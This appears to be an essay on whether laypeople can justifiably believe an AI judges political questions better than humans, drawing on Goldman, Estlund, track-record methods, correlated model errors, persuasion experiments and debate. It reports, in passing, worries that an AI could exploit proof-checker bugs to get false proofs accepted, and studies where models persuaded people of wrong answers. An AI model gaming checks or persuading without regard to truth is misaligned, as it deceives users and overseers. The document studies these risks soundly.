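# Can Superhuman AI Competence on Political Questions Be Demonstrated to Laypeople?

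## What would count as demonstrating political competence

People often rely on someone who knows more than they do, such as a doctor or a lawyer, and have to choose that person without the knowledge to check their advice. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. It asks how a layperson, someone who cannot judge a claim in a field from their own knowledge of that field, can justifiably decide which claimed expert to believe. The problem is old in politics. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, and that the hard part is finding out which of the two is wiser.

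AI systems have already solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, and some researchers expect future systems to outperform people in nearly every field. If one of these systems judged political questions better than any human, the people it advised might never be able to tell.

### The terms of the question

Political competence here means accuracy in judging what will happen in politics, what a policy would change and, if such questions have better and worse answers, what a government ought to do. It excludes many of the skills that make a politician successful, such as winning votes, because a system could be very good at changing minds and still have poor judgment. It also differs from "political superintelligence" as the Stanford political economist Andy Hall uses the term in *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026). Hall uses it for tools that help citizens, representatives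 and institutions to understand politics and act in it, and says he does not mean a system that would solve politics for them.

A claim that an AI is superhuman must specify the task and whom the AI outperforms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires an artificial superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field. As an illustration, it describes tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go.

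Superhuman political competence needs less breadth than general superintelligence, but the human competitors should be just as strong. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, discusses a system more likely to reach correct decisions than any humans, "individually or collectively". The comparison with groups matters because a system that beat the average voter, or the average professor of politics, might still lose to a good team. The humans also have to work without the system's help. Otherwise, as Genewein and colleagues point out about superintelligence in general, people could always match the system by building it and giving it the task.

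Who counts as a layperson depends on the field. A labour economist, for example, is a layperson about missile defence. If a system outperformed every expert, the experts would be at least partly laypeople too. They could follow some of its reasoning, but where it disagreed with them, their own knowledge would not settle who was right. Someone who cannot choose between two doctors can ask a third, but here any other human adviser would also be less competent than the system.

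A demonstration is evidence that gives a layperson good reason to believe that a source is more accurate. A source may be more accurate without laypeople being able to tell, and clever talk can persuade them without giving them a good reason. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a related dispute about "epistemic authorities", the sources to which people defer. Objectivists hold that such a source must really be in a better position to know, while subjectivists hold that somebody must believe that it is. The philosopher Christoph Jäger combines these views in a definition that requires the person to believe this correctly. But a correct belief can still be luck. If a user picks the most accurate of five chatbots because it is the most polite, their belief about which one to consult is true, but they have no good reason for it.

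Trust is different again, since it can rise or fall without new evidence of accuracy. In a survey of US adults, AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41% over the same period, during which the presidency changed hands. The quality of the information may also have changed, but that alone would not explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

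Demonstrating competence matters because people who can't tell whether an AI system judges better than they do may ignore good advice on decisions as grave as going to war, or defer to whatever sounds wisest. Some people may already be deferring to AI, since AP-NORC found that the share of US adults who use AI chatbots daily rose from 6% to 11% in two years. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that people deemed superintelligent, and warns of blind deference. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more hopeful account, in which an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning as long as they can assess its record. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues, however, that a radical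 gap in ability threatens people's capacity to make that assessment.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Proof that an AI system judged politics best would not show that it should govern. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which ones, but argues that nothing follows about who may give orders: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, yet their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to the government they live under.

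Estlund also argues that any justification for coercing people, including a claim about who the experts are, must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. This excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are simply mistaken. Even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, that does not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan (Cato Unbound 2006), Estlund applied the point to economists and the economically educated. Caplan's research on their opinions had controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund answered that some other trait, which nobody had yet thought to measure, might be correlated with higher education and skew people's judgment more than the education improves it. His objection requires only that a reasonable citizen could suspect this, even if the suspicion is wrong.

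AI systems invite the same suspicion. Hall reports that AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read a lot of the party's website but very little from established newspapers. A general test of ability would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

Demonstration could help only with this second point. Strong enough evidence might make it unreasonable to doubt that a system knows better, but it would not justify the step from knowing better to ruling. Writers disagree about how large that step is. Caplan wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" was a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections, if they worked, would defeat the case for democracy as well. Estlund's defence is that voting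 ranks no citizen as wiser than another and still does better than tossing a coin.

An AI system is not a class of citizens, so ranking it first need not place one group of people above the rest. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to government by the competent fail against rule by AI, but still rejects it because it would leave a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. Evidence that the system is accurate could not answer that objection.

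### A case where demonstration works

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. There was no paper to read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers certified the proof the next day. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), rests on four checks:

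1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The steps are valid. Several checking programs, including some that third parties had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

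The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted these four tests eight days before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored them to it.

Proof checkers also need to be checked. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner had not seen any system attempt this unprompted, but he had just built a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

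A layperson who cannot read Lean has to rely on other people's reports for all of this. Those reports are good evidence because many people ran the checks separately, and anyone with the skill and the computers could have exposed a failure. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists agreement among independent experts as one kind of evidence for novices in this position. A more readable proof would have helped a layperson very little. Torres records that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, appeared at about the same time, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

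Politics has no obvious counterpart to Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians did not need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to agree on what it says, but people who argue about whether a tax is wise often disagree about what "wise" means. A program also cannot check the case for the tax line by line and certify the conclusion.

The certificate applies only to the proof, not to the system that produced it, so the same 17 million lines would be just as valid if they came from a thoroughly unreliable system. When nobody can certify an individual answer, a layperson has to rely on the reliability of its source. The natural evidence for that is a track record, meaning a full list of the source's past answers and what turned out to be true. In such a record, a forecast that names an event and a date serves as the formal statement, and the outcome serves as the check.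 But a record supports the next answer only if the next question is similar enough to the earlier ones.

### One dispute, three questions

Suppose a proposal would raise a state's minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. All the figures in this example are invented. People who argue about the proposal disagree about at least three things.

One question is about an event, namely whether fewer teenagers in the state will have jobs a year after the rise than just before it. This is a checkable question, meaning that laypeople can see the answer for themselves, at once or later. In this case, they can wait a year and look up the official count.

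Another is a causal claim, such as that the minimum wage rise itself will reduce the number of teenagers in work. Testing it means comparing the state after the rise with the same state in the same year without the rise, which nobody can observe. Suppose a system forecasts that teenage employment will fall, and it falls by 2%. The forecast was correct. But if a recession would have caused a 3% fall without the rise, then the rise increased teenage employment, and anyone who took the correct forecast as proof that the rise destroyed jobs has the effect backwards. Economists can estimate what would have happened without the rise, for instance from similar states that didn't raise their minimum wage, but for a layperson that estimate is another expert claim.

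Deciding whether to support the rise also takes a value judgment. Suppose everybody agreed that it would give 100,000 workers an extra $2,000 a year and that 3,000 others would lose their jobs. Whether the trade-off is worth making is an evaluative question, meaning one about what is good, fair or more important. There is no agreed outcome to score answers against, and waiting a year would not produce one.

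"Should the state raise the minimum wage?" is a mixed question because it contains all three. Most political disputes are mixed in this way, since people want policies for their effects and weigh those effects differently. In the AP-NORC survey, 62% of US adults said it was easy to tell fact from opinion, but only 37% said it was easy to know whether information is true. A person can sincerely and sensibly say that the first is easy and the second is not, because the causal claim in the minimum wage question is plainly a claim of fact, but hardly anyone can check it alone.

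### The argument in five premises

To show laypeople that an AI system has superhuman political competence, someone would have to start from the questions they can check and reach the ones they cannot. The argument runs as follows:

1. Laypeople can check the answers to some political questions.
2. Evidence can show them that an AI system is superior to humans on those questions.
3. The skill carries over to contested questions.
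4. Contested questions have better and worse answers.
5. People would accept the proof.

If all five are true, laypeople could justifiably come to believe that an AI system judges contested political questions better than any human does. The first two alone would support the smaller claim that the system is better at questions such as whether teenage employment will fall.

Hall relies on something like the third premise in proposing geopolitical forecasting as a hard test for AI. In Hall's view, success at predicting events and trading in prediction markets, where people bet on them, would be "strong evidence" of a high degree of political reasoning. In the minimum-wage case, that would mean expecting the system with the best record of forecasting employment figures to give the best estimate of the wage rise's effect on them. This is plausible if the system forecasts well because it accurately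 models how employers respond to wages. But a system that mostly extends recent trends could have an excellent record without being able to identify what the rise changed.

Estlund offers a very thin notion of truth for the fourth premise. Anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust accepts that this claim is true, and so accepts at least one truth about what is right. This defeats the view that no political value judgment is better than any other, but it does not establish that the tradeoff between higher pay and lost jobs has a single best answer. If several answers are equally good, a superhuman judge cannot be more accurate in choosing among them. Hall is optimistic about AI, but he holds that many political problems come from conflicts of values that no amount of intelligence can resolve.

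The fifth premise is about psychology. People could reject excellent evidence because they dislike the conclusion or distrust the company that owns the system. By the definition above, the evidence would still count as a demonstration, even if it changed nobody's mind. Hall writes that even if developers fixed the political bias and naivety of current models, winning broad trust in them might take time.

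## How a layperson can tell who is an expert

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Testing a doctor's knowledge seems to take medical knowledge, and people who have that hardly need the doctor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the novice/expert problem to this passage. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that laypeople who lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones.

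### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial amount by an absolute standard, because someone can be slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public and still know little. Experts must also be able to use what they know to answer new questions. This definition doesn't depend on reputation, which charlatans can have and unrecognised geniuses lack.

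Grundmann, in a handbook chapter also called *Experts*, argues that reliably giving true answers is not enough to make someone an expert. In his example, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who instantly answers anything Max asks. Max can give a true answer to almost any mathematical question by asking Andrew, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that experts must have more evidence about their field than most people do and reason better from it.

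An AI system could be in Max's position. If it copied its forecasts from a prediction market, it would be as accurate as the market, and a layperson could sensibly use it. But it could never beat the market, and it would have no forecast for a question that nobody was betting on.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have for trusting one supposed expert over another:

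1. the arguments that each of them gives
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
4. signs of interests and biases
5. track records

Laypeople have difficulty using arguments to identify experts because the arguments rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson cannot check. In the minimum wage dispute, the claim that local employers have the power to hold wages down is esoteric, while the date the rise takes effect is exoteric, meaning that a layperson can check it. Laypeople are also badly placed to judge how strongly an esoteric premise supports a conclusion.

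Laypeople can still watch how two experts argue with each other. If one answers every point and the other never offers a rebuttal, Goldman thinks a layperson may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He calls this inference delicate, because a well-coached witness can also sound well informed. Grundmann gives it no substantial weight, since a quack may perform as well as a real expert. The inference is weaker still for AI systems, because they can argue fluently for either side of a question. Researchers have run experiments on debate and persuasion to find out how often the better arguer is right.

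### When several advisers agree

The majority view among experts is not always better supported, because additional experts who agree do not always add evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence. Suppose a layperson learns that an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H. The layperson should multiply the odds they gave to H by this ratio:

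P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

Now suppose that another expert, Y, believes H as well. The layperson should multiply the result by a further ratio:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y believes everything X believes, both probabilities in this second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and changes nothing. The ratio is also 1 (0.8 divided by 0.8) if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

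To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a layperson is 50% confident in a hypothesis, and X believes 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. Learning that X believes it raises the layperson's confidence to 80%. If Y is equally good and wholly independent of X, Y's agreement raises it to 94%. But if Y agrees with X 95% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement raises it only to about 83%.

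An expert can be usefully independent of a colleague by running a separate experiment or by looking hard for flaws in the colleague's reasons. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that laypeople may assume independence until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other.

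Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on much of the same text from the internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one of its datasets, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

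Later results point the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, so a user would have done better to ask the best model alone, which was right on 90.5%. Confidence may not help the user choose either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test of four models on 46 hard science questions. All four were wrong on six of the questions, and when models from different companies shared a wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it.

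Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can lead even people who have never met to the same mistake. None of these figures includes a human comparison. Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right, as long as they agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones.

Forecasting is closer to politics. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. By the usual formula for averaging, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), three models (n) with a correlation of 0.77 (r) are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

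Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The measure can also make forecasters look more dependent than they are. For example, two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently.

Newer models have the same problem to some degree. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models in a 2025 tournament made tightly correlated forecasts, although those of Grok 4 and a model with extra training were less correlated with the rest. A weaker forecaster that makes different mistakes can therefore improve a group more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes.

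Even fully independent agreement from experts can show only that an AI system is as good as those experts, not that it is better than every human. A superhuman system would correctly answer some questions that the experts get wrong, and on those questions the experts will say that it is mistaken.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement. A medical school awards a degree when its examiners are satisfied that the student has mastered the methods and facts they accept themselves. Eder and Brössel, in their literature survey *Experts*, object that the highest academic credentials go to people who change other experts' minds, for instance with new evidence.

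For AI systems, the nearest thing to a degree is a score on a standard test. This works well when the correct answers are known for certain, but an examiner who makes mistakes cannot recognise a better candidate. If the examiner's answer key is wrong on 10 questions out of 100, a candidate who gets every question right will score 90, while one who repeats all ten mistakes will score 100.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used language models as examiners. They report that each examiner overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models. Human examiners would have the same difficulty with a system that judged politics better than they do, if they could only check its answers against their own opinions.

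A layperson can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have been good at picking promising drugs to test, but even a reader who knew nothing about cancer would have had some reason to discount the favourable conclusions in reports they sponsored.

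The developer of an AI system profits when people believe the system gives good advice. It also has a stake in some of the political questions users ask, such as how strictly governments should regulate AI. Laypeople therefore have more reason to be suspicious of a model's advice on AI policy than of its advice on fishing quotas. Asking a rival company's model may not help, because the rival has the same stake. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the experts who might confirm an answer are biased too.

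### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. They seem to bring back Socrates' problem, since someone who cannot answer a field's questions also seems unable to tell which past answers were right. Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only from a particular standpoint, which can change with time. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see.

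If somebody repeatedly makes claims like this and they turn out to be true, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person has a way of knowing that others lack. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether it runs again after the repair an engineer recommended.

Goldman adds that luck is unlikely to explain a success when there are countless possible answers, as there were when engineers had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. Many political forecasts answer yes-or-no questions, which are easier to get right by luck, so showing expertise takes a longer record. Goldman admits that laypeople can seldom obtain one. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often two rival expert witnesses have been right. Records are easier to collect for an AI system, because a tester can give it thousands of questions and wait for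 the outcomes, but a dishonest developer can also fake the records.

Goldman did not say exactly how a layperson should use a record. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, borrows a method from machine learning. In each round, several advisers make a forecast, the layperson combines their forecasts into one, and then everyone sees the outcome. Each adviser receives a loss, a penalty that grows with the error. The layperson never has to decide who the real expert is, and instead takes an average in which advisers with smaller total losses count for more. In one version, the weight of adviser i is

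wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−ηLⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is adviser i's total loss so far, the sum in the denominator runs over all advisers, and η is a learning rate that sets how sharply an adviser's weight falls as its loss grows. Suppose an AI system has a total loss of 8 and a human expert has a total loss of 10. With a learning rate of 1, the system gets 88% of the weight and the human gets 12%. If the system now forecasts a 70% chance of an event and the human forecasts 30%, the layperson's forecast is about 65%. A learning rate of 0.1 would give the system only 55% of the weight.

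With a suitable learning rate, the layperson is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best adviser, however events turn out. For M advisers and T rounds, the layperson's average loss exceeds the best adviser's by at most a term proportional to √(ln M / T). A hundred times as many rounds cuts this term to a tenth, while going from 10 advisers to 1,000 raises it by only about 73%. The guarantee holds when losses have an upper limit and the layperson can average the advisers' forecasts, as with probabilities.

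Herrmann sees a political advantage in this. In a polarised society, each side can put its own experts into the pool, and a side that believes its experts forecast better should expect them to end up with most of the weight. But the method is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best adviser in the pool, who may still be bad. It also works only if the layperson can see the outcomes. Herrmann imagines a reliable computer that checks mathematicians' answers, so that even people who could not work out an answer themselves could see whether it was right. The proof checker Lean does this for formally written proofs.

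Huang's *Track Records* reports a much less encouraging result from a computer simulation of a scientific community. The simulated scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each one tosses the coin once per round and updates their beliefs, some more carefully than others. They can all see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version the scientists rely only on their own tosses, and in the other they also move towards the opinions of those with the best records. Across 600 runs, listening to the best predictors made the community less accurate on average. It also weakened the link between a scientist's standing in the community and the accuracy of their beliefs.

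After a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records by chance, and the others move towards their opinions. Once everyone believes nearly the same thing, people can no longer use the records to tell good judges from bad ones. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who says 72% has an expected squared error only 0.0004 larger than someone who says 70%, and it would take a very large number of tosses to notice the difference.

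Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, and a little when half of them chose their informants at random.

This is consistent with Herrmann's result, because Herrmann's layperson only listens and so doesn't affect the advisers' forecasts. Huang's scientists advise each other, and they lose their independence by listening. Huang also discusses a more optimistic model in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult, so the harm depends on how quickly people start to follow the leaders. The practical risk for AI is that human forecasters start copying a system after an early run of success, in which case a later comparison between them and the system would show very little.

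Spiro looked for signs of such copying on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts did move towards the answers language models would produce, but no more than expected if people were simply getting closer to the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it cannot rule out some influence.

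### Whether laypeople can use the evidence

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the internet can judge which scientists to trust. She ranks sources from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of the field in question. She also lists signs of dishonesty, such as quoting people out of context, and signs of irresponsibility, such as repeating a claim without responding to a refutation. In her example of the latter, someone claims that there are no fossils of transitional species, a paleontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to the whale, and the person repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still tell that the person has not responded to the paleontologist's evidence.

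Anderson's test case is climate change. Starting from Wikipedia, a reader could quickly learn that 97% of actively publishing climatologists in one survey agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming. The reader could also find that only about 1,400 of the 31,072 people who signed a petition against this view claimed a doctorate in a relevant subject. Yet in a 2010 poll, 48% of Americans thought that claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated. Anderson concludes that people can judge experts but often are not disposed to do so, and she blames misleading news reports, political segregation and a tendency to trust experts who share one's values.

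Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, denies that laypeople can tell who is an expert. Levy accepts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria distinguish good experts from bad ones, but argues that it takes expertise to apply them when a dispute persists. Climate sceptics, for example, may accept that most scientists disagree with them but say that the consensus is groupthink. To answer that, a layperson would have to know how much scientists in the field rely on each other and how much they should, which differs between disciplines.

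Levy has a similar objection to track records. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the new ones work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed new ones. In politics, people may also disagree about whether an expert's past advice succeeded. Experts still dispute whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the number of deaths, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure. Levy thinks disputes usually don't last when the record is plain enough for laypeople to read.

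According to Levy, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor and someone who thinks universities are corrupt will not, though both are judging by credentials. Anderson's climate example fits this account because her reader has to trust Wikipedia, the surveys it cites and the academies that signed statements. Grundmann similarly thinks that laypeople can rely on agreement among experts only if they first trust science as an institution that admits competent people.

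Levy's argument is weaker against a public record of forecasts. He concedes that laypeople can easily read some records, but says these rarely matter because people have already used them. People cannot have already used the record of a new AI system whose forecasts have not yet come due. Supporters of opposing parties can usually agree on who won an election, even if they learn it from different newspapers. They are much less likely to agree on whether the winner's policies worked, and to judge that, a layperson must again choose which experts to trust.

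Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, distinguishes fields by how hard it is for outsiders to identify experts. Some fields are obvious, meaning an ordinary adult can see whether their experts succeed. Anyone can tell whether an axe-thrower hits the target, or notice that planes rarely crash and so trust aeronautical engineers. In subtle fields, such as particle physics, outsiders cannot tell good work from bad. But they can trust particle physicists indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on their work and anyone can see whether a reactor runs. Nguyen calls a subtle field a cognitive island if no obvious field depends on it, so that only experts can identify other experts.

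Nguyen's most likely examples of islands are morality and art, and he suspects that macroeconomics may be another. On an island, people choose advisers by their own judgment, so bad judgment leads them to bad advisers, who make it worse. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a wise moral adviser will probably pick another racist. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

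In the minimum wage dispute, laypeople can check how many teenagers are in work. They can't directly check how the wage rise affected that number, but they might be able to test expertise on it indirectly, if the people who understand such effects also forecast employment better. Expertise on whether higher pay for many workers is worth the loss of some jobs seems harder to test, even indirectly. A voter who asks several AI systems that question and keeps the one that sounds most sensible is choosing an adviser using the same judgment they wanted the adviser to improve.

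## Whether winning arguments shows knowledge

Goldman thinks laypeople can get some idea of who knows more by watching two experts argue. Suppose two economists, Ana and Ben, debate a minimum wage rise in front of a voter. Whenever Ben cites a study, Ana explains what is wrong with it, but when Ana cites one, Ben has no answer. The voter can't tell whether Ana's criticisms are sound, but can see that Ben offers none of his own. Goldman calls Ana's advantage "dialectical superiority".

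The voter reasons that superior knowledge best explains how well Ana argued, and that she is therefore more likely to be right. This reasoning doesn't require the voter to accept any of Ana's premises, but it fails if there is a better explanation for her performance. If Ana is a brilliant debater who would have beaten Ben whichever side she argued, her victory is no evidence about the minimum wage.

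By Bayes' rule, the voter should multiply the odds that Ana is right by this ratio:

P(Ana wins, if she is right) / P(Ana wins, if she is wrong)

If Ana wins 80% of her debates when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, the ratio of the two rates is 2, and a voter who was 50% confident in her conclusion should become 67% confident after she wins. If she wins 90% of them either way, the ratio is 1 and the voter learns nothing from her win about whether she is right. Winning is therefore evidence of being right only to the extent that being right makes winning more likely. Researchers can test whether an AI system's wins depend on being right by making it argue both sides.

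### AI persuasion on political issues

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 issues, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model that was trying to persuade them. On average, they ended up about 9 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.

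They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. When the newer GPT-4o followed that strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it followed others.

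The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a model was. The models apparently made more mistakes as they included more information, and these mistakes did not stop them from persuading listeners. This does not mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. One model told to make up information became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and earned bonuses for being persuasive. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

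The models' advantage seems to have come from replying faster and at greater length. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the models had to match human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had since been coached. Goldman had warned that quick, smooth replies can make a skilled debater look better informed than they are.

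Listeners were also very poor at noticing errors. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The models' persuasive effect fell from 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but a layperson who has to choose an adviser today can't wait that long.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots on issues including whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Chatbots that argued against the rise increased the share of people opposing it by about 14 percentage points, compared with an estimated 6 points for a campaign advertisement. In a second experiment, the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view, defending the rise to its opponents and attacking it to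 its supporters. The researchers report that their results mostly held for both stances. So a chatbot that wins an argument with someone about the minimum wage could also have argued the opposite case well.

### Whether the truth wins more often

None of these experiments can show whether the right side of a political issue wins more often, because there is no agreed list of right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In one experiment, participants answered a question alone and then discussed it with an adviser who disagreed with them. The adviser was either another person or GPT-5, and the researchers randomly assigned it to defend the right answer or the wrong one.

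Human advisers won people over 65% of the time when they defended the right answer and 33% of the time when they defended the wrong one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. By the formula above, a listener who starts out 50% confident in the adviser's answer should become 66% confident after a human adviser wins them over, but only 55% after GPT-5 does. The gap between human advisers and GPT-5 could be due to chance. But across all four experiments combined, AI advisers won people over 81% of the time with right answers and 71% with wrong ones, which would raise the listener's confidence only to 53%.

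The truth had a much larger advantage among listeners who were already confident. When people were 90% confident in their first answer, an AI adviser was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed if it was defending the truth. When they were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. Most of the advantage came from people who were confidently right and kept their answer. This is little help to laypeople, who usually have no well-founded opinion to start with.

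In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants could tell a good AI assistant from a bad one by its track record but not by its arguments. Each participant had four conversations with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth, the assistant tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were very confident about. Among participants who were not told the correct answers along the way, the assistant that had always been wrong succeeded 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among those who were told, the assistant that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time and the one that had always been right 67%.

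Paying people to persuade others doesn't seem to make them as persuasive as AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz for a reward talked either to the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to a person with an incentive to persuade them. Claude was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, so it made the quiz-takers more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

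### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to make winning depend on being right. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is correct. Because the debaters are equally skilled, skill alone should not decide the result. Each debater also has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A single adviser can leave out an awkward study, but an opponent who knows about it will bring it up. The judge then has to settle only the point in dispute. The researchers assume that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

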